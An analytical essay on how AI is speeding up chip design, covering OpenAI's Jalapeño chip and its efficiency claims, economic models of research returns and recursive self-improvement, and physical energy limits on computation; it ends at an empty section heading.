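AI was only one of the reasons for the speed. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's experience and its own close coordination of hardware and software. The designers avoided difficult features such as stacking processor dies. Ho told Tom's Hardware that he would not promise nine months for other chips, although he expects AI to speed up their development. Without a similar project that used no AI, nobody can say how many months the models saved.

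### What AI did and what standard tools still did

OpenAI's engineers wrote much of Jalapeño in XLS, a language closer to ordinary programming than Verilog, and software then translated that code into Verilog. Language models handled this style well. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) describes how the models analysed and wrote parts of the design and the engineers checked the results. OpenAI's team averaged fewer than 100 people.

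AI contributed much less to the physical layout, which relied largely on Broadcom and human engineers, according to Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años*. For sign-off, the last checks before tape-out, the team used standard EDA tools to test whether signals arrive on time and stay clean. Ho said there is "no real alternative today".

The clearest improvements are in arithmetic circuits. One redesigned multiplier used about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes cut logic-gate area by 10% across the matrix unit, which does most of the chip's multiplying, and by 13% across the vector unit. Its engineers had reported an 8% cut for the vector unit at Hot Chips, and OpenAI does not explain the difference.

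These savings apply to individual logic blocks, not the whole chip, as Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out. For example, if the two units fill 40% of a die and both shrink by 10%, the die shrinks by 4% and about 4% more dies fit on a wafer. OpenAI says the manufactured chips show that the new circuits work, but it has not reported making a chip with the original circuits for comparison.

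AI also helped after the chips came back from the factory. New hardware needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. In one test of an attention kernel, performance rose from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours, according to Infobae. That rise is large mostly because the kernel started out so slow, so a comparison with human experts is more informative. On selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' kernels.

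### Jalapeño's efficiency

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, which use the B200 and B300 chips. The comparison uses InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) and answers of about 1,000. The table gives the highest number of tokens processed per second per kilowatt of rated chip power.

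| Model | Jalapeño | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 (GB200) | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 (GB300) | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 (GB300) | 1.5 |

Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, half the B300's 1,400, so one Jalapeño chip processes fewer tokens per second on Kimi K2.5, about 12,700 compared with 16,600 for one B300. But the B300 has two large processor dies and Jalapeño has one, so Jalapeño processes about 1.5 times as many tokens per die.

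The comparison also leaves out a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. When Nvidia's system used it on DeepSeek R1 and Jalapeño did not, Jalapeño's advantage fell from 1.7 to about 1.5.

Much of the advantage probably doesn't come from AI's help. Jalapeño uses TSMC's 3 nm process and the new HBM4 memory, while Blackwell uses a 4 nm process and older memory. Nvidia's Rubin is a fairer comparison because it uses the same process and HBM4, and its die is a similar size. Shan and colleagues give a 4-bit peak of 13.4 petaFLOP per second for Jalapeño's revised version and 17.5 for one Rubin die (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP), which makes Jalapeño's peak 23% lower. Rubin draws 900 to 1,150 watts per die, so Jalapeño's peak per watt is between 2% lower and 26% higher than Rubin's.

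Jalapeño may do better than that in actual use. In the SemiAnalysis comparison, it produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in its best public results, even without drafting. Both systems still had immature software.

OpenAI supplied all of Jalapeño's performance figures. SemiAnalysis staff watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the chip was as accurate as Nvidia's chips on a mathematics test. They did not run the full set of tests, and they had no results for long, multi-step tasks, which strain the system more. OpenAI's own statements are the only evidence for the size of the AI contribution and the circuit savings.

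Jalapeño's efficiency is also weak evidence of how efficient training can be. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not design the chip to train new models and still depends heavily on Nvidia and others.

### Other projects: results, agreements and funding

In a second case from commercial design, OpenAI's model rewrote circuit code for chipmaker AMD's main GPU and improved power, performance and area by up to 14% over heavily optimised versions. OpenAI describes this as about a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it has sent for manufacturing. The 14% figure doesn't mean the whole GPU will be 14% faster. Gains on AMD's next main CPU were below 10%.

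In September 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys agreed to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model trained to operate Synopsys's tools. OpenAI receives licences for the tools, and the companies will share revenue. They plan to sell the model, computing power and tool licences together, according to Huxiu. If the model learns from reliable tools, it could waste fewer attempts on designs that look good early but fail later. The project is still a plan, and no results have been published.

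Ricursive Intelligence, whose founders want AI to design the chips that run the next AI, raised 300 million dollars in January 2026 at a valuation of 4 billion. The funding shows that investors expect progress, but the announcement includes no chip or measured improvement that would show how much AI has achieved. Another startup, Cognichip, claims that its agents can cut months of design work to days in an interview for the Tom's Hardware article *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*.

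Chip companies adopt such tools slowly because mistakes are expensive. In a typical trial that Huxiu describes, fewer than ten engineers test an agent for 12 to 18 months before their company decides whether to use it more widely.

### Calculating the time from design to deployment

The time from the start of a design to useful compute is:

Total time = design time + time after tape-out

If design takes 24 months and the later steps take 12, the total is 36 months. Cutting design to 9 months reduces the total to 21. Even if AI cut design time to zero, a chip would still take 12 months to reach users, so faster design can make the whole process at most three times as fast.

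The 12 months are a round number. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, put fabrication on advanced processes at 14 to 20 weeks and packaging and testing at about six more, for a total of roughly five to six months. Jalapeño's first chips fit this range. They came back in May 2026, about six months after tape-out.

Finished chips then need testing, working software and qualification (proof that they run reliably). OpenAI plans to begin deployment by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year.

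| Step for Jalapeño | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging of the first chips | November 2025 to May 2026 | 6 |
| Testing, software and qualification | May to December 2026 (planned) | 7 |
| Growth to large-scale production | During 2027 (planned) | 12 |

First deployment therefore comes about 13 months after tape-out, and most of the output comes about 25 months after. An experienced company can be quicker. Rubin took about ten months, from tape-out in October 2025 to its first customer shipments in August 2026. The next table combines different design times with Jalapeño's timeline for the later steps.

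| Design time | Months to first deployment | Months to most of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (the old norm) | 37 | 49 |
| 16 months (Jalapeño from the first hiring) | 29 | 41 |
| 9 months (Jalapeño from the first RTL code) | 22 | 34 |
| No time at all | 13 | 25 |

A forecast of total compute should use the last column, because a few early systems add little. Cutting design from 24 months to 9 shortens that path by 31%, compared with 42% in the example with round numbers. The 9-month row leaves out architecture work, so 16 months is the safer figure for a whole project.

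Revisions can add time. By August 2026, a second version of Jalapeño was in the fab, with about 25% better performance per watt. If OpenAI uses that version for large-scale production, then design work on the final product continued after November 2025. A forecaster who counts design time only up to the first tape-out would miss that work.

AI can also shorten some later steps. It already reduces the wait for software by speeding up kernel writing, and it can speed up the calculation of photomask patterns. But manufacturing still takes months, and the times above apply only if a fab has room for the new chip.

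### Faster designs and better designs

A shorter design time can bring improvements forward without making growth permanently faster. Suppose new manufacturing processes and memory make chips 1.35 times as good each year, whatever the design time. If AI then delivers each chip eight months sooner, the newest chip at any date is 1.35^(8/12), or about 1.22, times as good as it would have been. That advantage stays at 22%, and chips still improve 1.35-fold a year. Even eliminating a 24-month design time would give only a one-time gain of 1.35², or about 1.8-fold.

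Growth speeds up only if the extra designs bring extra progress. AMD reported a year of progress in under five months, which suggests that they can, but this result covers selected circuits over a short period. The easiest savings may also come first.

Ho expects new technology to limit how often OpenAI releases chips. He told Tom's Hardware that the company could complete designs quickly but probably wouldn't do so one after another, because a chip that is 2% better is not worth replacing a fleet for. A faster team can still start later and design for newer AI models. On Jalapeño, the engineers made major changes up to the day they froze the RTL code.

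The evidence that AI improves chip designs is more direct than the evidence that it speeds up design work, but the gains are small compared with the normal rate of improvement. Even if AMD's best result of 14% applied to the performance of a whole chip, it would equal about five months of progress at 1.35-fold a year. AI would have to find gains of that size repeatedly to raise the growth rate.

The second Jalapeño chip is approaching tape-out and will show whether OpenAI can develop a chip as quickly again. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* reports that it is due in 2028, with yearly updates afterwards. Nvidia already aims to release a new AI chip every year.

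## Estimating what extra research effort buys

Design gains like AMD's may get harder to find as chips improve, but AI could supply far more research labour than chip companies have ever employed. Whether the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty depends on the returns to research, meaning how many times chip performance per dollar doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

### The growing effort behind Moore's law

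Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split technological growth into two factors:

Growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

If research productivity were constant, twice as many chip researchers would make chips improve twice as fast. The four economists tested this on Moore's law. They used a growth rate of 35% a year, which is the continuously compounded rate at which transistors per chip double every two years.

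The estimate of the number of researchers starts with the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world. Dividing that total by the average income of American men with at least four years of college gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Some of the money was spent on equipment and materials, so the measure covers experiments as well as people.

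By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the final article, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020.

The estimate has two weaknesses. The economists assumed steady growth in transistor counts instead of measuring it year by year, although any slowdown would make the fall in productivity larger. They could also have missed some research from the early years, which would exaggerate the rise in effort. To limit this, they included firms such as Fairchild that led the industry in 1971 and later declined.

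### Where Forethought's five doublings come from

Forethought draws a more hopeful conclusion from the history of chips. It estimates that each doubling of hardware research input produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. It also estimates a roughly 65% chance that the chip technology loop would sustain acceleration by itself, provided regulation and other human obstacles don't slow it. Acceleration here means that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

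The figure of 5 comes from a 2023 report by Tom Davidson, one of Forethought's authors. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, publishes the report. Davidson simulated hardware research together with software research and spending on AI training.

The figures for Moore's law give almost the same number. From 1971 to 2014, transistors per chip doubled 21.5 times. Research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.17 doublings, so each doubling of effort came with about 5.2 doublings of transistors per chip. This isn't independent confirmation, because both results describe the same industry.

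The estimate depends on which research counts as chip research. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions, using patents to estimate how much of a firm's research concerned semiconductors. The last column of the table below divides 21.5 by the number of doublings of research effort.

| Research counted | Rise in effort | Doublings of transistors per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor research only | 8-fold | 7.2 |
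| The same, with less weight on conglomerates | 11-fold | 6.2 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 2.5 |

The Intel row is the least reliable. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so the 347-fold rise mostly reflects Intel's growth from a small company into a large one.

The estimated return also depends on how progress is measured. It falls from 5.2 to about 3.8 if the measure is transistors per square millimetre, which doubled every 2.7 years. The latest doubling took four and a half years, and at that pace the return is only about 2.3, if research effort still doubles every ten years or so.

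### Why both readings can be right

Economists use a standard model for this question. Let A be chip performance per dollar and L the amount of research labour. Then:

Increase in A per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. At a lower λ they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

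Growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

If labour is fixed and β is positive, growth slows as A rises. To keep growth steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. The returns to research, r = λ/β, therefore equal the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. For Moore's law, r is 35/6.8, or about 5.

Setting λ to 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 0.2 for chips, compared with 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and 4.5 to 7.2 for corn yields. The low β means that chip improvements get harder to find relatively slowly. Research productivity still fell fast because companies greatly expanded research and pushed the technology so far.

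If β = 0.2 and the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 13%, so the rate halves after five doublings. On this pessimistic reading, the industry has to keep hiring researchers to maintain its growth rate.

Suppose AI does all the research, and companies spend a fixed amount on running it. When performance per dollar doubles, the same budget runs twice as many AI researchers. L therefore rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is above 1. With r = 5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 74%.

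So AI researchers could speed up progress even at the same value of β that meant companies had to hire 18 times as many researchers, because better chips would allow more AI researchers to run, whereas they never increased the number of human engineers.

### How much of the work AI has to do

Chip research also needs test wafers, measuring instruments and laboratory space, and better AI does not directly supply these. Let s be the share of research input that consists of thinking. A common way to combine the two is:

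Research input = thinking^s × other inputs^(1−s)

If AI supplies all the thinking and the other inputs stay fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(sλ−β), so growth accelerates only if s × r > 1. Thinking's share of research input, s, must therefore exceed 20% at r = 5 and 43% at r = 2.3.

The next table shows how long successive doublings of A would take with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, if the first took 24 months.

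| Share of research input from AI thinking | s × r | Second doubling (months) | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 27.6 | 31.7 | 36.4 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 25.7 | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| 20% | 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 60% | 3 | 18.2 | 13.8 | 10.4 |
| 100% | 5 | 13.8 | 7.9 | 4.5 |

The table leaves out manufacturing delays, so the shortest times are unrealistic. Jalapeño takes about 13 months to go from tape-out to first deployment, and a chip must exist before it can help design the one two generations later. The model also assumes that AI companies replace all their chips whenever a better one appears.

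Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, use this kind of reasoning to reach the 65%. They describe the work as a rough research note, and they get there in four steps:

1. They start with r = 5 for all inputs to hardware research.
2. They assume that thinking is 60% of those inputs, which reduces the figure to 3.
3. They double it to 6, because better chips can train more capable models as well as run more copies of them.
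4. They lower it to about 4, because the easiest improvements come first.

They then lower their estimate further, without quantifying the reduction, because experts believe that current chip technology is approaching its limits. They still consider a value above 1 likely, and the 65% probability they give it is a judgement rather than a calculated result. They also point out that extra compute may not make AI more intelligent, and that greater intelligence may do little for research that other obstacles already limit.

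The result holds even from a much lower starting point. With r = 2.3 and a 60% share, s × r is 1.4 even without the doubling in the third step. But the 60% is an assumption, and it covers process research as well as chip design. If AI took over only the thinking involved in chip design, and that made up 15% of research input, s × r would be 0.75 at r = 5 and progress would slow. The 65% is therefore too high for AI-driven chip design alone.

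A loop too weak to sustain itself can still bring a large one-time gain. Suppose AI permanently increases the amount of thinking tenfold, and thinking is 60% of research input. Total input rises by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, so chips at first improve four times as fast. With no further increase in input, growth falls back to its old rate once chips are 1,000 times as good, after about 11 years. The same progress would take 20 years at the pace of Moore's law, with companies still expanding research as before. Rising difficulty eventually absorbs the extra effort, but physical limits might stop progress first.

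We can estimate only the ratio λ/β from past growth rates. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* notes that λ may be lower for a sudden increase in research than for a gradual one. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, r is still 5, but ten times the total input makes progress only 3.2 times as fast at first. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses the same problem for AI software. As its title suggests, a low λ can delay an acceleration that we would expect from the historical ratio.

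### Can thinking replace experiments?

The formula with the share s makes the strong assumption that a large enough increase in thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. The historical record doesn't test this, because chip companies hired more researchers and bought more wafers and test machines at the same time. The figure of five doublings describes what happened when all the inputs grew together.

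Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can largely replace the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes, below 1 for complements and exactly 1 for the formula above. At σ = 0 the inputs are strict complements, and the scarcer one determines the amount of research.

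Suppose a process team needs one test wafer for every new idea and its line can run 100 test wafers a month. If AI raises the number of ideas from 100 to 1,000 a month, the team can still test only 100. It may choose better ideas to test, but then thinking is replacing some experiments, and the two are no longer strict complements.

The table below shows total research input, which starts at 1, as thinking increases and equipment stays fixed. Thinking has a weight of 60% except in the first row, where the scarcer input alone determines the total. The last column adapts the conditions for sustained acceleration that *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives for AI software.

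| Thinking and experiments | σ | Input with 10 times the thinking | Input with 100 times the thinking | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict complements | 0 | 1 | 1 | β < 0 |
| Complements | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | β < 0 |
| Intermediate | 1 | 4.0 | 15.8 | s × λ > β |
| Perfect substitutes | No limit | 6.4 | 60.4 | λ > β |

With complements, no amount of thinking can raise research input above a fixed level, which is 2.5 in the second row. Sustained acceleration would then require a β below zero, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If β were below zero, human researchers would already produce acceleration without AI. The β for Moore's law is 0.2, so chips do not meet this condition.

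Even when inputs are complements, more thinking can speed up progress temporarily. In the second row, ten times the thinking makes chips improve 2.2 times as fast at first. Growth returns to its old rate after about eight years, when chips are roughly 50 times as good. At the pace of Moore's law, that improvement would have taken 11 years. If the inputs are strict complements, the extra thinking doesn't speed up progress at all.

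The evidence on σ is thin. Whitfill and Wu estimated it for AI research using wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they measured experiments by the amount of compute, σ was 2.58, which makes researchers and experiments substitutes. It fell to −0.10 when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which researchers and experiments are strict complements.

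The two estimates differ because compute got cheaper while the largest models grew. A company could buy more compute per researcher every year, but each full-scale experiment cost more. Both estimates use only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training.

Their data don't include wafer runs, but the same question applies to chip research. Researchers may learn little about a new manufacturing process from an experiment on an old one. If each new process needs more expensive test runs, the second estimate is the better one to use.

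Extra research effort probably affects chip design and process research differently. A design team's experiments are mostly simulations and layout runs on computers, so cheaper compute lets the team run more of them. Engineers developing a new transistor have to make it and measure it, and each wafer spends months in the factory. More thought can reduce the number of wafer runs through better simulations or better-chosen tests, but the engineers still have to make and test the final version. The same limit applies to yield learning, in which engineers find and remove the causes of defects in a working fab.

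Forethought recognises part of this difficulty. It expects AI to automate chip research later than software research, because hardware experiments are physical and give slower feedback. Specialists also pass on much of their knowledge directly to trainees, which leaves little written material for training AI. Forethought's 60% share allows for physical inputs, but multiplying r by a fixed share amounts to assuming σ is 1. If σ is lower, that share shrinks as thinking becomes plentiful.

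### The general condition for a feedback loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a rule that covers all these cases. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the feedback loops add up to more than 1. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed.

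The chip model has two loops:

- Existing technology affects the next improvement directly. This loop has a strength of 1 − β, or 0.8.
- Better chips run more AI researchers (elasticity 1), who increase research input (0.6, the share of thinking), which produces more improvements (λ = 1). The strength of this loop is 1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

The total is 1.4, so progress accelerates. But if thinking and experiments are complements and equipment is fixed, the 0.6 shrinks as the amount of thinking grows. At σ = 0.5, it falls to 0.2 once thinking has grown sixfold, which brings the total to exactly 1 and stops the acceleration. At ten times the thinking, the total is 0.93 and progress is slowing down. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

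They also apply the rule to AI software, where they estimate that algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown, which means a return of 1 instead of 5. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. By their estimates, software progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

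The actual effect has been at most about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the effect of each point is increasing.

They leave hardware to future work, but their formula gives a rough threshold for chips if better chips increase AI training compute in the same proportion. With a return of 5, each point would have to raise chip research input by only a fifth as much, or 3%. The 9% comes from software engineers who can test their work on a computer, not from people who develop transistors or lithography machines. Fixed equipment would lower the figure for hardware developers as AI improved.

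Equipment does not have to stay fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add an economic loop in which AI raises output and the extra income pays for more research. In their simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough.

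For chips, the extra income would have to go toward test lines, measuring instruments and lithography machines. Fabs take years to upgrade or build, so this feedback loop is much slower than one that runs through design software.

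## Finding the ceiling on operations per joule

Energy sets one of the firmest physical limits on how far research can improve chips, because every operation turns some electricity into heat. In 2023 Ho and colleagues estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100. Chipmakers have since achieved little of that improvement at 16 bits, but faster progress would bring them to the limit sooner.

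### Where a chip's energy goes

Nearly all chips use complementary metal-oxide semiconductor (CMOS) circuits, in which a 1 or a 0 is a high or low voltage on a tiny capacitor. Changing a 0 to a 1 charges the capacitor, which draws energy CV² from the supply, where C is the capacitance and V is the supply voltage. Half of this energy becomes heat as the capacitor charges, and the other half becomes heat when it discharges.

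A chip loses energy in three main ways:

- Transistors charge and discharge each other's gates, the electrodes that turn them on and off.
- The wires between transistors also act as capacitors. At 0.7 volts, a wire one millimetre long takes about 100 femtojoules to charge (1 fJ is 10⁻¹⁵ joules).
- A little current leaks through the transistors even when nothing switches.

The table gives typical costs that Ho and colleagues collected for modern processors.

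| Event | Energy (fJ) |
|---|---|
| Leakage through one transistor in the time of one switch | 0.001 |
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 |
| One 16-bit operation | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 |

The H100 uses about 700 fJ per 16-bit operation at its peak, of which the arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth. Much of the rest goes into moving data, including from memory. Transistors need less energy as they shrink, but the capacitance of a millimetre of wire stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire.

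Leakage once looked likely to become the largest use of power in chips. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 billionths of an ampere, a typical figure for older flat transistors, the chip would waste 520 watts while idle. Since the 2010s, chipmakers have used fin-shaped transistors that leak far less. Using one published leakage figure for these transistors, the same calculation gives about 0.01 watts.

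### The voltage floor and the heat limit

Lowering the voltage is the most effective way to save energy, because the energy per switch falls with the square of the voltage. But the voltage must be high enough to keep a transistor's on and off states distinct. At room temperature, a conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts on its gate to change the current tenfold. At 36 millivolts, the theoretical minimum for a working circuit, it carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the low voltage saves.

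Leakage raises the floor further, because a circuit switches more slowly at low voltage and its transistors leak for longer during each operation. The table shows the voltages Ho and colleagues take from earlier research and the saving each would bring.

| Supply voltage | Where the figure comes from | Energy saving over 0.7 V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 V | Chips in use | None |
| 0.6 V | The industry's 2022 roadmap, which runs to 2037 | 1.4-fold |
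| 0.5 V | A practical floor: 0.2 V to limit leakage and 0.3 V to drive enough current | 2-fold |
| 0.2 V | Lowest total energy in studies of small circuits | 12-fold |
| 0.036 V | Theoretical minimum | 380-fold |

The energy of each operation also limits speed, because a chip that cannot get rid of its heat has to slow down:

Operations per second ≤ heat removed per second × operations per joule

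For example, if a cooling system can remove 2,000 watts from a chip with the H100's efficiency, the chip cannot exceed 2.8 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Adding transistors doesn't raise this limit, since some would have to sit idle.

Chipmakers have raised this limit with better cooling. The A100 of 2020 gives off about 0.5 watts per square millimetre of silicon and the H100 about 0.9. Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts for its new Rubin chip in performance comparisons, or about 1.1 watts per square millimetre. It cools Rubin racks entirely with liquid. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the liquid can enter at 45 °C, which means many sites will not need chillers. That saves electricity in the building but does not change the chip's operations per joule.

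### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. The argument relies on entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in:

1. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states. Its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
2. Erasing the cell sets it to 0 whatever it held before. Only one state remains possible, so the cell's entropy falls to zero.
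3. Total entropy cannot decrease, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Raising the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by k ln 2 takes kT ln 2 of heat.

At room temperature (300 kelvin), kT ln 2 is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs a single bit, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, and the circuit has lost the information about which one did. But chips today use far more energy than Landauer's limit, with even the most efficient gate in the first table using about 35,000 times as much.

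### How Ho and colleagues estimate the ceiling

A real circuit needs more than the Landauer minimum because it has to be reliable and has to charge wires. Ho and colleagues therefore add up the energy of one operation in a chip that engineers have optimised as far as possible. They choose 4-bit operations because short formats need the least energy, and they start with three terms:

Energy per operation = transistor switching + wire charging + leakage

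They then drop leakage, which they find negligible as long as the supply voltage stays high enough. The other two terms are:

Transistor switching = Q × N

Wire charging = c × L × N × V²

Q is the energy of one switch, and N is the number of switches per operation. The second formula assumes one wire for each switch, with length L and capacitance c per metre.

The estimate of N starts with a simple 4-bit multiplier, which needs 368 transistors, rounded down to 300 to allow for optimisation. In a typical chip about 10% of transistors switch in a given cycle, so at least 30 switch per operation. Real chips also need control circuits. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them are used for these operations, that is ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. The upper end of the range for N therefore allows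 for a tenfold overhead and little saving from inactive transistors.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | At least ten times Landauer's limit, for reliability |
| N | 30 to 3,000 | A bare multiplier, up to one with large overheads |
| c | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | A tenfold improvement, down to none |
| L | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of future transistor gates |
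| V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Low enough to include the 0.2 V optimum for small circuits, up to the industry roadmap |

With the middle value of each range, both terms come to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which would put the ceiling at about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The published central estimate is lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, because it comes from a simulation that draws random values from every range. Whenever one term comes out much larger than the other, it makes up most of the total. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five.

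Comparing the 4-bit ceiling with the H100 requires another assumption, because the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic. The number of gates in a simple multiplier is proportional to the square of the number of bits, so Ho and colleagues assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. The 16-bit ceiling is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the 1.4 × 10¹² that the H100 reaches at 16 bits. They interpret this as a 50% chance that improvement will stop before it reaches 207-fold. One standard deviation either way gives roughly the 50- to 1,000-fold range they report.

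The estimate may be too high. It counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, whereas the H100's power figure covers the whole chip and its memory. It also allows for a tenfold fall in wire capacitance per metre, despite the lack of progress from 2007 to 2022. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues exclude optical links, carbon nanotube wires and designs that compute inside the memory from their definition of conventional chips, so engineers could exceed the ceiling by adding one of these to an otherwise ordinary processor.

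The ceiling would still allow a very large training run. In their summary for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues calculate that, at that efficiency, a year of the world's primary energy consumption would power about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations, roughly ten billion times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

### How much of the room chipmakers have used

The next table divides each recent chip's dense peak speed by its power and compares the result with the ceiling in the same number format. Rubin's specifications come from Nvidia. The 4-bit speed and 750-watt limit of Maia 200, an AI chip for running trained models, come from Microsoft's *Maia 200*. The chip's 16-bit speed and the figures for Google's TPU v7 come from heise's *Microsoft Azure*.

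| Chip | Power (W) | 16-bit operations per joule | Room left at 16 bits | 4-bit operations per joule | Room left at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207-fold | 2.8 × 10¹² (at 8-bit speed) | 1,700-fold |
| Maia 200 | 750 | 1.7 × 10¹² | 170-fold | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 350-fold |
| TPU v7 | 1,000 (estimate) | 2.3 × 10¹² | 130-fold | None | None |
| Rubin | 1,800 (assumed) | 2.2 × 10¹² | 130-fold | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 240-fold |

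At 16 bits, the best of these chips is only about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, so chipmakers have used about 0.7 of the 7.7 doublings that were available in 2023. Progress at 16 bits has also been slow since 2024, when Epoch AI already listed a Meta chip at 2.1 × 10¹² operations per joule. That figure would have doubled by now at the 40% annual growth that Epoch AI measured.

At 4 bits, the gain is about sevenfold, because designers have devoted more of each chip to short formats. Real chips fall short of the 16-fold difference in the conversion. Rubin is 8.75 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, and AMD's MI455X, launched in July 2026, is 8 times as fast. For a forecast about 4-bit computing, it is safer to compare a chip's 4-bit efficiency directly with the original ceiling, which leaves room for about a 240-fold improvement over Rubin.

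The power figures are uncertain too. heise lists an estimated 880 watts for Maia 200, which would lower its efficiency by 15%. Rubin's 1,800 watts is an assumption in Nvidia's performance comparisons rather than a rated maximum. At 2,300 watts, the top of the range in the SemiAnalysis comparison, Rubin would be only 1.2 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits.

Nvidia also advertises a sparse peak of 50 petaFLOP per second for Rubin at 4 bits, and a dense peak of 35. ServeTheHome reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin's new way of skipping multiplications works on most models without retraining. If so, users could get some of this extra speed, but it would come from doing less arithmetic rather than from using less energy per operation.

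### What design can contribute without better manufacturing

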